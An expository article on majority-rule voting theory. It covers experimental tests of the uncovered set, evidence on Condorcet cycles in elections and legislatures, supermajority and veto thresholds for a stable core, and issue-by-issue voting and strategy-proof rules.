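A rival explanation fits the older experiments equally well. It predicts that a committee that keeps replacing policies is more likely to settle near the *strong point*, the policy beaten by the smallest area of other policies, because policies further away can be beaten by more alternatives. Grofman and Godfrey report that this explanation also accounts for about 90 per cent of the outcomes. The two theories are hard to tell apart because the strong point lies inside the uncovered set.

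Bianco and colleagues describe a test that divided the plane into four slices around the strong point. If only distance from the strong point mattered, each slice should have contained about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, outcomes were more common in slices that contained more of the uncovered set. This result favours the uncovered set, although its proponents ran the test.

Neither theory explains how people who don't know about the uncovered set choose policies in it. Grofman and Godfrey suggest that members begin by holding out for their ideal points and gradually lower their demands, and that voting stops when the current policy is good enough for a majority. They simulated this process and came reasonably close to the real outcomes, but ran each version only one to three times.

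### Does it matter whether there is a core?

Most of these committees made only one final decision, so their results cannot show whether a group would later change its mind. In an experiment in Cologne in 2012 and 2013, each committee made 20 decisions in a row, and each outcome became the starting point for the next vote. The experiment tested the political scientist William Riker's prediction that policy would swing widely when the core is empty. Riker also expected larger swings when there was more conflict, because unhappy losers have more reason to overturn the result.

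The experiment involved 240 people in 48 committees of five. Half the committees had a core and half did not. Within each half, the members' ideal points were close together in some committees and far apart in others. The policy space measured 200 units by 150. In each round, the computer picked a random member, who could propose a new policy or keep the current one. Everyone could see how much every member would earn from each policy.

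| Ideal points | Average change in policy per round, with a core | Without a core |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 6.0 units | 9.4 units |
| Far apart | 24.9 units | 27.5 units |

Removing the core made little difference. The extra movement was borderline statistically significant when the ideal points were close together and could easily have been chance when they were far apart. Conflict had a much larger effect, and it destabilized committees with a core about as much as those without one.

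Committees with a core also chose it less often than the theory predicts, in only 90 of 480 decisions. Fifteen of the 24 committees reached the core at some point, but 12 of them later left it. In theory, this should be impossible, since no majority gains by leaving the core.

Concern for fairness may explain the committees' choices. In a quarter of all decisions, the proposer put forward a policy that paid them less than the current one. Most of these proposals came from members who were already doing well. Proposals that raised the lowest payoff in the group were more likely to pass. Committees with a core tended to move away from it, towards the member whose ideal point was furthest out.

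Sauermann argues in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* that tests of the uncovered set overlook motives such as fairness, because they assume that voters care only about their own payoffs. Sauermann also ran the Cologne experiment and had earlier published with André Kaiser on fairness in majority decisions. Fairness is easier to pursue when everyone can see all the payoffs. In Fiorina and Plott's committees, where payoffs were private, members near the centre sometimes gave way to pleas from those on the fringe, often mistakenly believing that everyone was paid on the same scale. The fringe members could end up with significantly more money than those who gave way.

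### Cycles in elections

Outside the laboratory, the largest body of evidence comes from voters' opinions of parties and candidates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys taken between 1996 and 2021. About 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and calculated the winner of each head-to-head vote.

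All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did all but one of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru's in 2011, had a cycle that disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Cycles can also exist further down the rankings, even when one option beats all the others. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates they checked, five formed a cycle.

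A survey could miss a cycle by chance, especially in a close race. To test for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the new samples contained a cycle.

Narrow margins seldom produce a cycle, and the Dutch election of 2017 shows why. Among 938 respondents, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. If the first two results were reversed, the three parties would form a cycle. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last help to reverse both, and there were just 50 of them. Adding other kinds of voters helps with at most one reversal and often works against the other. So although each result was close, a cycle would require an unlikely combination of errors.

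D66 lies between the other two parties on the left–right scale. Fewer than a fifth of respondents ranked it last of the three, so about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences. Black's theorem requires every voter to have such preferences, but in practice majorities usually avoid cycles if few voters rank the middle party last.

The surveys cover only the options offered to voters, and the data exclude most US presidential elections because respondents rated only two candidates. Studies of other data have found a few probable cycles, including one in Denmark in 1994 and one in the United States in 2016. Desai and Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, but all had a core.

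### Few options and many

Cycles among the parties were extremely rare, even though voters in most of these elections did not share a single left–right dimension, which would have explained the lack of cycles. When Barbaro and Kurella analysed the ratings statistically, they needed two dimensions to describe voters' preferences in 34 per cent of the elections and three in 49 per cent. The core is almost always empty in spaces like these.

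The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of options. Suppose the hygiene panel may choose only among its members' three ideal points. A's ideal point, (0, 0), beats B's because A and C prefer it, and beats C's because A and B prefer it. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle. If members may instead propose any policy, (1, 1) defeats (0, 0) because B and C both prefer it, and every policy can lose to some other policy.

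An election survey resembles the first situation. It can show that one party would beat each of the others, but not that this party would beat a new one with a better-chosen programme. Such a programme almost always exists in theory, though somebody has to find it, and voters have to notice and believe the difference. The scarcity of cycles among existing parties is therefore encouraging for election methods that rely on head-to-head comparisons, but it is much weaker evidence that majority decisions are stable in a legislature that can amend a bill in any direction.

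### Legislatures

Legislatures come closer to choosing from a whole space of policies, but the evidence on them is thinner and relies on estimates of what members wanted. Bianco and colleagues describe a 1974 US Senate debate on an education bill. The two main issues were how much federal money schools should get and whether to bus children to schools outside their neighbourhoods for racial integration. The Democratic leadership introduced a bill that was very liberal on both.

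Estimates of the senators' ideal points put the uncovered set in a small area that was much more conservative on race than the original bill. Four changes adopted on the floor moved the bill into that area. The final version lay outside the uncovered set of the Democratic majority alone, which suggests that the party's leaders did not control the result. In all three Senate debates studied, the final outcome was in the uncovered set of the whole chamber.

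In a two-dimensional analysis of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, covering security and religion, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner after the 1992 election. A Condorcet winner in two dimensions is almost impossible when many individuals vote separately, but a large party near the centre counts as many voters with the same ideal point, which relaxes Plott's symmetry condition.

In 1996, Israel began electing its prime minister directly, on a separate ballot. Voters' views had barely changed, but many now felt free to support small parties with their other vote. The Knesset's uncovered set grew from a single point to a sizeable area, and the Knesset later repealed the reform. Bianco and colleagues attribute the reform's failure to the larger uncovered set, though we cannot rule out other causes from one country's experience.

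Researchers have also looked for cycles in legislatures. Browne and Hamm found evidence of one in the French National Assembly's work on an electoral reform in 1951. Stratmann looked for indirect signs in US federal grants from 1985 to 1990. If unstable majorities made congressional districts take turns at winning, their six-year totals should have been more equal than their grants in any one year, but the totals varied more. This is evidence against a regular rotation of winners, but the comparison alone does not rule out coalitions that change at random, since unrelated gains and losses from year to year would also make the totals vary more.

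### Riker, Mackie and the meaning of a majority

Riker concluded from the theorems that an election result cannot be read as the will of the people. In 1980, he wrote that in politics "there are no equilibria to predict", and in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) he extended the argument to the value of voting. If majority preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the order of the votes or on who manipulates them. If reasonable voting methods pick different winners from the same rankings, the winner depends on the method. And since nobody can see voters' true preferences, nobody can tell which results came about in these ways. Riker still valued elections as a way to remove officials.

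Riker believed that cycles were common and offered examples from history, including the events that led to the American Civil War. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases and argued that all of them rest on false assumptions about what the people involved wanted.

Such disputes can arise when a legislature has not voted on every pair of options. If it amends a bill and then votes the amended bill down, a historian who claims there was a cycle must show that a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill. The legislature never voted on that question, so the historian has to reconstruct members' preferences, and a different reconstruction can yield no cycle.

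The survey evidence supports Mackie on how often cycles occur, at least among parties and candidates, but it gives more support to Riker's point about voting methods. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner became president in only 78 per cent of the presidential elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the most votes, but the survey suggests that he would have lost a head-to-head vote against each of his rivals. Methods that use voters' full rankings disagree less. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, chose the Condorcet winner in about 93 per cent of cases.

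An empty core is also not enough to establish Riker's conclusion. If a committee without a core nearly always chooses a policy near the middle of its members' ideal points, the result still reflects their preferences, even if a different order of proposals would have led to a somewhat different policy. This objection to Riker is weaker when one person controls the agenda.

Instability may also have advantages. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* gives the example of a legislature that has to divide a tax among three equal factions. Starting from equal shares, two factions can agree to pay a sixth each and leave two-thirds to the other. But the losing faction can then offer one of the winners a better deal, and so on without end. If there were only two factions, the majority could permanently put most of the tax on the minority, which would have nobody to bargain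 with.

In *Federalist* 10, James Madison argued that a large republic protects minorities because it contains so many factions that no single one is likely to be a majority. The cycle over the tax is one way this protection could work. But Madison also saw the harm in laws that keep changing. In *Federalist* 62, he asked what prudent merchant would risk his fortune on a new branch of commerce when his plans might become illegal before he could carry them out.

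## Do larger majorities or vetoes restore stability?

One remedy for laws that keep changing is to make them harder to change. The Catholic Church did this with papal elections in 1179, when the Third Lateran Council raised the requirement from a simple majority of the cardinals to two-thirds. Popes elected by a simple majority had several times faced a rival pope. Saari reports historian of religion Richard Kieckhefer's explanation that the change worked because a rival who starts with the third of the cardinals who opposed the pope must still win over half of the pope's original supporters. Under a simple majority, a few defections could be enough.

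### How large a majority?

On the three-member hygiene panel, the only larger majority is unanimity. Requiring it ends the panel's cycle, since one member opposed each step. Larger groups can also set thresholds between a simple majority and unanimity. Suppose the panel has nine members, three at each of the original ideal points, A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (2, 6). If a change needs six votes, any two of these groups can still outvote the third, and the panel can still go from (1, 1) to (4, 3) to (3, 0) and back. If a change needs seven votes, it needs support from all three groups. For any policy in the triangle ABC, there is no alternative that all three groups prefer, so every policy in the triangle is in the core.

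Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that if policies have d dimensions, a core always exists when a change needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. This is more than half the votes in one dimension, two-thirds in two and three-quarters in three. If a change needs only that share or less, some combinations of preferences leave the core empty. The theorem assumes that the policy space is bounded and has no gaps or dents, and that preferences are continuous and convex. Convex preferences mean that a compromise between two policies is never worse than both of them.

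The hygiene panel is an example of the worst case. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe Greenberg's general version, which puts one voter at each corner of a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and so on. As on the panel, the voters at the corners of some face can always agree on a change. In d dimensions, d of the d + 1 voters support the change, and only one is left to object.

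Above the threshold, stability comes from the overlap between winning coalitions. With Euclidean preferences, each coalition has a region spanned by its members' ideal points, such as the segment between two points or the triangle formed by three. All the members prefer the nearest point in this region to a policy outside it, but they cannot agree on any move from a policy inside it. The core is therefore the set of points that lie in every winning coalition's region.

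When a nine-member panel needs seven votes, a winning coalition leaves out at most two members. Any three winning coalitions leave out at most six between them, so at least three members belong to all three, and their ideal points lie in all three regions. Helly's theorem then implies that all the regions share a point, because a finite number of convex regions in a plane have a common point if every three of them do. In d dimensions, the theorem requires every d + 1 regions to share a point. With n voters and a threshold of q votes, d + 1 winning coalitions leave out at most (d + 1)(n − q) voters, which is less than n exactly when q is greater than dn/(d + 1), Greenberg's threshold.

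The same geometry rules out cycles. Suppose p is any policy in the core and a winning coalition prefers y to x. The coalition's ideal points all lie on y's side of the line that separates supporters from opponents. Since p lies in the region those points span, it is on y's side too. Every successful vote therefore moves policy closer to p, so policy can never return to where it started.

### The Nakamura number

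Many voting rules do more than count equal votes. Shareholders have different numbers of votes, and some laws need a majority in each of two chambers. The *Nakamura number*, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, measures how much winning coalitions overlap under any such rule. Keiding and Peleg (2001), in *Stable voting procedures for committees in economic environments*, define it as the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common. For the three-member panel under majority rule, it is three, because any two of the pairs AB, BC and AC share a member but no member belongs to all three.

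When a group chooses from a finite list, a cycle among k options needs k winning coalitions, one for each step. If all these coalitions shared a member, that member would prefer each option to the one before it all the way round the cycle, which no consistent ranking allows. A cycle therefore needs at least as many options as the Nakamura number. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) shows that a rule guarantees a core if and only if there are fewer options than this number. The three councillors had a Nakamura number of three and three possible uses for their land, which is just enough for a cycle.

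When policies vary along d dimensions, a rule that gives no one a veto guarantees a core only if d is at most the Nakamura number minus two. This matches the condition in the argument from Helly's theorem, that every d + 1 winning coalitions share a member. The table applies both results to a nine-member body.

| Votes needed | Members a winning coalition can leave out | Nakamura number | Dimensions with a guaranteed core | Options with a guaranteed core |
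|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | up to 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | up to 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | up to 3 | up to 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | up to 7 | up to 8 |
| 9 | 0 | none | any number | any number |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six does not extend the guarantee of stability to more dimensions, because three coalitions of six can still have no member in common. Raising it from seven to eight extends the guarantee by four dimensions. Unanimity has no Nakamura number, because every winning coalition includes every member.

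### Vetoes

A rule can have this advantage without giving everyone a veto. It is enough for one member to belong to every winning coalition, since nothing can then pass without that member's consent. The members who belong to every winning coalition form a *veto group*, or collegium, and voting theorists call a rule with such members *collegial*. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council form a veto group because each can block a substantive resolution.

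Lawyers call a court collegial when its judges decide together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase "collegial court" in this sense. Voting theorists would not call such a court collegial if it decides cases by simple majority, because no judge has a veto.

A veto-holder prevents cycles in any number of dimensions. A proposal passes only if the veto-holder prefers it to the current policy, so policy can only move up the veto-holder's ranking. This argument requires neither distances nor a policy space. The veto-holder's ideal point is always in the core because the veto-holder would block any move away from it.

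Suppose A has a veto on the three-member panel, so a proposal needs A's vote and one other. Starting from (4, 3), A and B can adopt (3, 0), and A and C can then replace it with (1, 1). Under majority rule, B and C would now restore (4, 3), but A can block them. A and B can instead move policy to (1, 0), which both prefer to (1, 1), and A and C can then move it to (0.1, 0.3), which both prefer to (1, 0). Policy is now close to A's ideal point, (0, 0), which is the only policy in the core. A needs only one partner for each change, so A can side with B on one vote and C on the next.

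If A and B both have vetoes, they have to compromise, and the core is the line between their ideal points. C's vote then makes no difference. If all three have vetoes, the core is the whole triangle. Giving more voters a veto makes power more equal but leaves more policies that nobody can change.

More flexible rules, such as those requiring different majorities for different pairs of options, do not avoid the problem. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) kept Arrow's conditions on rankings, unanimity and pairwise comparison but weakened his consistency condition, requiring only that the group's preferences contain no cycles. They showed that if there are more options than people, somebody must have a veto over at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100 per cent. Greenberg's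 theorem avoids this conclusion only because it assumes convex preferences.

### Stability below the guaranteed threshold

Greenberg's threshold rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Crès and Ünver note that constitutions and company charters rarely require more than about 70 per cent of the vote, which is enough to guarantee a core in at most two dimensions. Election programmes often cover dozens of issues. But Greenberg's threshold guarantees a core for every possible arrangement of voters, and a smaller majority is enough for most groups.

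Saari's thresholds for a core that can survive small changes in preferences also cover larger majorities. Schofield, Grofman and Feld, in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, call such a core structurally stable. With Euclidean preferences and a rule that requires q of n votes, short of unanimity, a structurally stable core is possible in up to 2q − n dimensions. As under simple majority rule, this limit equals the number of supporters the losing side must win over from the winning side, here q − (n − q). For a nine-member body, the limit is one dimension when five votes are required, three when six are required, five with seven and seven with eight.

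These limits show where a core that survives small changes in preferences can exist, while those in the table show where a core must exist. When nine members vote in three dimensions and six votes are required, some arrangements of their preferences have such a core and others have no core at all. Above three dimensions, a core exists only in contrived arrangements that a slight change in preferences would upset. The limits can be a little higher if preferences are not Euclidean and the threshold is above three-quarters. For example, when 30 of 35 votes are required, the limit rises from 25 dimensions to 26.

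In a large electorate, even a tiny increase in the threshold allows stability in many dimensions. Saari calculates that with about half a million voters, a requirement of 50.01 per cent could support a core in 100 dimensions, though a real city of that size would not necessarily have one. Miller's simulated legislatures give a better idea of what to expect. With 435 voters in two dimensions, a threshold of 291 votes is needed to guarantee a core. When Miller scatters the voters at random, a core exists with a threshold of 230, about 53 per cent. The same threshold is enough when the voters form two opposed clusters, even though their yolk is much larger.

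Crès and Ünver give another reason why modest thresholds may be enough. Parties bundle issues, so a candidate's position on one issue usually predicts their position on others, and voters compare programmes along a few ideological dimensions. Starting from Greenberg's worst case, Crès and Ünver chose these bundles at random. As the number of issues grew, the voters' positions on the ideological dimensions became almost perfectly balanced, and the average position became stable under simple majority rule. This result depends on random bundling, but parties choose their programmes deliberately and can bundle issues in less balanced ways.

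### The 64 per cent rule

When the population of voters is large, the majority needed to guarantee stability does not have to keep rising with the number of dimensions. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved that a 64 per cent majority rule eliminates cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict both individual preferences, which can be Euclidean, and the distribution of ideal points. The ideal points must fill a convex region, and their density must be concave, meaning that the density halfway between any two points in the region is at least the average of the densities at those points. The density can therefore fall away from a single peak, but it cannot dip and rise again.

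If the ideal points are spread evenly over the region, a share of 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d is enough to guarantee a core.

| Dimensions | Share needed for any convex preferences | Share needed for evenly spread ideal points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 2 | more than 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | more than 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | more than 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 63.2% |

The policy that no rival can beat is the ideal point of the *mean voter*, which is the average of all the voters' ideal points. Suppose a city's voters are spread evenly over the triangle ABC, so the average is at about (2.67, 2). A rival's supporters all lie on one side of a line, with the average on the other side. The rival gets the most votes when the line passes very close to the average and is parallel to a side of the triangle, with the supporters between the line and that side. The other voters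 then occupy a smaller triangle with about two-thirds of the original height and therefore four-ninths of the area. The rival gets almost five-ninths of the votes, or 56 per cent. Spreading the voters evenly over any other convex region would not give a rival a larger share.

If the density of voters is concave but not uniform, a rival to the mean voter's ideal point can win slightly more votes, up to 58 per cent in two dimensions, but always less than 64 per cent however many dimensions there are. A proposal can therefore get 64 per cent only if the mean voter prefers it to the status quo. This in effect gives the mean voter a veto, even though there may be no such voter, and each successful vote moves policy closer to the mean voter's ideal point.

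Polarization violates the assumption, because the density of voters dips between clusters. If 70 per cent of voters are in one tight cluster and 30 per cent in another, the average lies between them, and the larger cluster has enough votes to move policy from there towards itself. A core still exists, at the larger cluster. But if there are three equal clusters at A, B and C, any two have 67 per cent of the votes, so the hygiene panel's cycle returns even under a 64 per cent rule. With more dimensions and more clusters, the majority needed for stability rises towards 100 per cent again.

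### The price of stability

Requiring larger majorities creates a core by making change harder, and it usually leaves many policies unbeaten. On the five-member school board, whose ideal budgets are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10 million, simple majority rule leads to 4 million. If a change needs four votes, every budget from 3 to 8 million is in the core, so the outcome depends on which budget the board inherited. A board that starts at 8 million keeps that budget, although three of the five members want to spend half as much or less. It would also keep a budget of 3 million, although three members want more.

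This is the bias towards the status quo that May's neutrality condition rules out. Supermajority rules, which people sometimes defend as a protection for minorities, protect only minorities that are content with the existing policy. On a nine-member body that needs seven votes, three members can keep a policy in place against the other six, but three members harmed by it need four more votes to change it. Dividing power between two chambers has a similar effect. Miller notes that if each chamber decides a one-dimensional question by simple majority, every policy between the two chambers' medians is unbeaten.

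The stability may also be less valuable in practice than in theory. In most experiments, committees without a core still chose policies near the middle of their members' ideal points. Such a committee gains little from a higher threshold and loses some of its ability to correct mistakes. A higher threshold helps more when one person controls the agenda and could exploit a cycle.

Supermajority rules can shift power even when there is no status quo to protect. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek 2012) studies a committee that keeps voting between two options until one gets the required majority, with each delay leaving the members worse off. The median voter determines the result under simple majority rule, but a more extreme voter does under a supermajority rule.

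Cardona and Ponsatí (2008) reached a more favourable conclusion about large majorities. In their model, impatient people bargain over a one-dimensional policy, and a randomly chosen member makes each proposal. If the members' ideal points are symmetrically distributed, every member prefers unanimity to any smaller majority. A plausible reason is that a proposer who needs everybody's consent has to compromise more than one who needs only half the votes. However, this result may not hold in a legislature where members who like the existing law can wait.

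The best-known defence of supermajorities concerns constitutional rules, such as how elections work or what powers a court has. People make long-term plans around these rules, and a temporary majority could otherwise rewrite them to stay in power. Ordinary laws can still change by simple majority within the constitution. The United States follows this pattern. Congress usually proposes constitutional amendments by a two-thirds vote in each house, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify them, which means 38 of the 50 states, or 76 per cent. If each state counts as one voter, ratification alone meets Greenberg's threshold for three dimensions.

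The same requirement that protects a constitution's merits also makes its faults hard for later generations to correct. Saari therefore suggests choosing the smallest majority that can support a core for the number of issues a group usually faces. For a nine-member body with three issues, that would be six votes. Requiring seven would guarantee a core, but it would also let three members block a change that the other six want.

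## What happens when each dimension is voted on separately?

Larger majorities and vetoes create stability by making changes harder to pass. A group can also create stability by limiting which changes anyone may propose. Suppose the hygiene panel keeps simple majority rule but votes on one dimension at a time, first on the strictness of the standards and then on the money for inspectors.

The members' median positions are a strictness of 2 and no extra spending, so the panel adopts (2, 0) regardless of where it starts or which dimension it votes on first. From (4, 3), it passes through (2, 3) if it votes on strictness first and through (4, 0) if it votes on spending first.

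Because (2, 0) is at the median on both dimensions, no proposal that changes only one of them can defeat it, but a proposal that changes both can. Moving to (1, 1) would pass by two votes to one, since it reduces A's distance from 2 to 1.41 and C's from 6 to 5.10. A would accept a million in spending to get looser standards, and C would accept looser standards to get the million. The policy (2, 0) remains the outcome only because the panel votes on each dimension separately and so never votes on this trade.

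### Dividing the question

Many assemblies already have a rule of this kind. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used manual of parliamentary procedure, any member can insist on separate votes when a motion combines independent resolutions on different subjects. *On Division of the Question* (Kadane 1972) shows that if the chair automatically splits every amendment in this way, the combination of medians defeats every amendment, and no other policy does. A series of successful amendments leads to this combination from any starting point.

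Kadane also proved that if a Condorcet winner exists, it is the combination of medians, so voting on each dimension separately selects it. These results assume that members vote sincerely and have *separable preferences*, meaning that what they want on one dimension does not depend on what the group decides on the others.

Splitting a proposal can change whether it passes. Suppose a new constitution has three controversial provisions, each with 80 per cent support. A different 20 per cent of voters oppose each one strongly enough to reject the whole document. Every provision would pass on its own, but the full document would get only 40 per cent of the vote.

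Kadane found a matching pattern in nine US states that voted on constitutional revisions in the late 1960s. Five states each offered voters a single package, and all five lost. The other four split their revisions into a total of 37 parts, and 35 passed. The difference is large, though nine states are a small sample and the single packages may have been more ambitious.

Separate votes can also leave everybody worse off. In another of Kadane's examples, a three-member committee considers three measures, each of which takes a dollar from one member and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. Each measure passes by two votes to one, and together they cost every member forty cents. All three members would support an amendment to drop all the measures, but if the chair splits the amendment, each part fails. Under *Robert's Rules*, the amendment is split only if a member asks, and no member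 would ask in this case.

### Structure-induced equilibrium

Gerald Kramer observed in 1972 that many institutions vote issue by issue, as Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) recount in *Voting on multiple issues*. He proved that this procedure has an equilibrium even when voters look ahead and vote strategically, provided their preferences are continuous, convex and separable.

In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle built a broader theory of how organizations produce stability. He focused on committees that divide up the work, jurisdictions that define each committee's subject, and rules that limit how the full body can amend a committee's proposals. A *structure-induced equilibrium* is a policy that no proposal allowed under these rules can defeat. A majority may still prefer another policy, but the rules prevent a vote between the two.

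Suppose a city council has one committee for hygiene standards and another for the budget. A *germaneness rule* requires every amendment to concern the same subject as the bill, so nobody can add money for inspectors to a bill on standards. The council therefore never votes between (1, 1) and (2, 0).

Such rules can also protect policies far from the median. Suppose only C may propose changes to the inspection budget. If the policy is (2, 3), A and B would both vote to cut the three million in extra spending, but C will not propose a cut, and A and B will vote down any increase. With strictness at 2, C's control over budget proposals makes any extra spending from zero to six million stable.

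### Choosing the questions

The panel could describe the same policies using different dimensions. It could vote first on the sum of strictness and spending, x + y, which measures how tough the policy is overall, and then on the difference, y − x, which measures how far the policy relies on inspectors rather than strict standards. On the sum, the members want 0, 6 and 8, so the median is 6. On the difference, they want 0, −6 and 4, so the median is 0. Strictness and spending must therefore be equal and add up to 6, which gives (3, 3).

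Geometrically, the panel has rotated its axes by 45 degrees, which changes the result even though the members' ideal points stay the same. Another pair of perpendicular axes gives a third result.

| What the panel votes on | Result | A policy that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | (2, 0) | (4, 2) |
| x + y and y − x | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| 2x + y and 2y − x | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |

Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, use the example of a university department hiring a professor. The department could first choose between junior and senior candidates and then between theoretical and empirical researchers. Or it could vote on the candidates' ideology and on whether they study big questions or narrower ones. The two pairs of dimensions might describe the candidates equally well but lead to different appointments. They suspect that this explains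 some of the arguing over procedure in faculty meetings.

The choice of axes has a limited effect on the result, however. In two dimensions, the result always lies where two perpendicular median lines cross. Every median line touches the yolk, so neither line is more than one yolk radius from the yolk's centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the crossing point is at most √2 radii from the centre. With m dimensions, the limit is √m radii.

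For the hygiene panel, every possible result is therefore within 2.6 units of the centre. In a large group with a small yolk, the results all lie close together, and Feld and Grofman suggest that members may do better to tolerate an unfavourable set of dimensions than to fight over it. In two dimensions, all the results also lie in the uncovered set. If there is a Condorcet winner, every pair of perpendicular axes leads to it.

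The order of the votes can affect the result, but only when the axes are not perpendicular. If the panel first sets the sum at 6 and then votes on strictness, members can only trade strictness against spending. Their preferred levels of strictness are then 3, 6 and 1, so the panel again reaches (3, 3). But if it first sets strictness at 2 and then votes on the sum, the second vote decides only spending, and the panel ends up at (2, 0). Gershkov and colleagues prove that once a group has voted on the sum, any second question that settles the policy leads to the same result.

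### When one decision depends on another

Some people want strict standards only if there are enough inspectors to enforce them. Others might accept either stricter standards or more inspections but think both together would put too much pressure on restaurants. Such preferences are not separable. Suppose a five-member council is considering both measures.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
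|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | standards only | inspectors only | neither | both |
| Two | inspectors only | standards only | neither | both |
| One | both | standards only | inspectors only | neither |

If the council votes on the two measures at the same time and each member supports only the measures in their first choice, both pass by three votes to two, even though passing both is the last choice of four of the five members.

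Members can avoid this only by guessing how the other vote will go. Someone whose first choice is "standards only" should vote for stricter standards if the inspectors will lose, but against them if the inspectors will win. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this the political exposure problem. A sensible voter should also consider that their vote on the standards matters only when the other members are evenly split, and that such a split may be a clue to how they will vote on the inspectors.

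Voting on one measure after the other helps, because members know the first result when they cast their second vote. Suppose members again follow their first choices in the first vote. If the standards come first, they pass, and everyone except the fifth member then votes against the inspectors. If the inspectors come first, they pass and the standards fail, so the order of the votes decides which measure the council adopts.

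Members who look ahead will realize that only one measure can pass, whichever is voted on first. The first vote is then effectively a choice between the two measures, and the fifth member's preference for standards decides it. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang show in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* that even perfectly rational voters who look ahead and know one another's preferences can choose a combination that they all rank near the bottom.

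Sometimes there is a natural order for voting on the issues. *Aggregating Dependency Graphs* describes three people who have to agree on a starter, a main course and a wine. The right wine is white with oysters or trout and red otherwise, so they can vote on the food first and the wine last. The council's two measures have no such order, because the case for each depends on the other.

When each dimension has many possible levels, theorists distinguish between voting on the dimensions in a fixed order and looking for a policy whose level on each dimension is the majority's choice, given its level on the other. In *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010) compare the two approaches and show that there is generally no Condorcet winner among two-dimensional policies, even if voters differ in only one characteristic.

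### Honest votes and private deals

If the panel chose the average strictness instead of the median, the result would be 2.67. B, who wants 6, could raise the average to 6 by claiming to want 16. As with the school board's budget, exaggerating does not move the median, which stays at 2. B can move it only by asking for less than 2, which makes the result worse for B. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Taking the median on each dimension is strategy-proof when preferences are separable.

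In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied rules for a single dimension that use only members' reported ideal points. He identified all those that are strategy-proof, treat members equally and never choose a Pareto-dominated policy. Each one takes the median of the members' reports and a set of fixed "phantom" reports, one fewer than the number of members. The five members of the school board have ideal budgets of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10 million. If two phantoms are at zero and two are at a very high budget, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 4 million. If all four are at zero, the result is 1 million, because all five members want at least that much and one wants no more. The phantoms therefore work much like a requirement for a larger majority.

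In 1983, Kim Border and James Jordan showed that for separable preferences with quadratic losses, every strategy-proof rule consists of a separate strategy-proof rule for each dimension. Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti reached a similar conclusion in 1993 for a wider class of single-peaked preferences. A group that wants voters to report their preferences honestly therefore has little choice but to decide each dimension separately.

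Euclidean preferences do not determine which dimensions to vote on, because rotating the axes does not change distances. Gershkov and colleagues explain that the median rule is strategy-proof for any pair of perpendicular axes, as long as the group fixes them in advance. With two dimensions and an odd number of members, the result is also never Pareto-dominated, but with three or more dimensions it can be.

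Under a strategy-proof rule, no voter can gain by misreporting alone, but voters can still gain by misreporting together. On the hygiene panel, C could claim to want strictness of 1 instead of 2 if A claimed to want one million in spending instead of nothing. The medians would then be (1, 1), which A and C both prefer to (2, 0). But if A keeps the bargain, C does better by voting honestly, because (2, 1) is closer to C's ideal point than (1, 1). Likewise, if C keeps it, A does better by voting honestly and getting (1, 0). Separate votes make such trades harder to enforce, especially if the ballots are secret. Under an open agenda, A and C could put both changes in one motion and would not have to trust each other.

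### Choosing axes to raise welfare

Members have a reason to be honest whichever perpendicular axes the group uses, so the group can choose the axes that lead to the best results. Gershkov and colleagues measure each member's loss by the squared distance between the policy and that member's ideal point, which means the average loss is lowest at the mean of the ideal points. The group cannot adopt the mean directly, because members would exaggerate their positions. But it can rotate the axes, which leaves the mean in place and can move the point where the medians meet closer to it.

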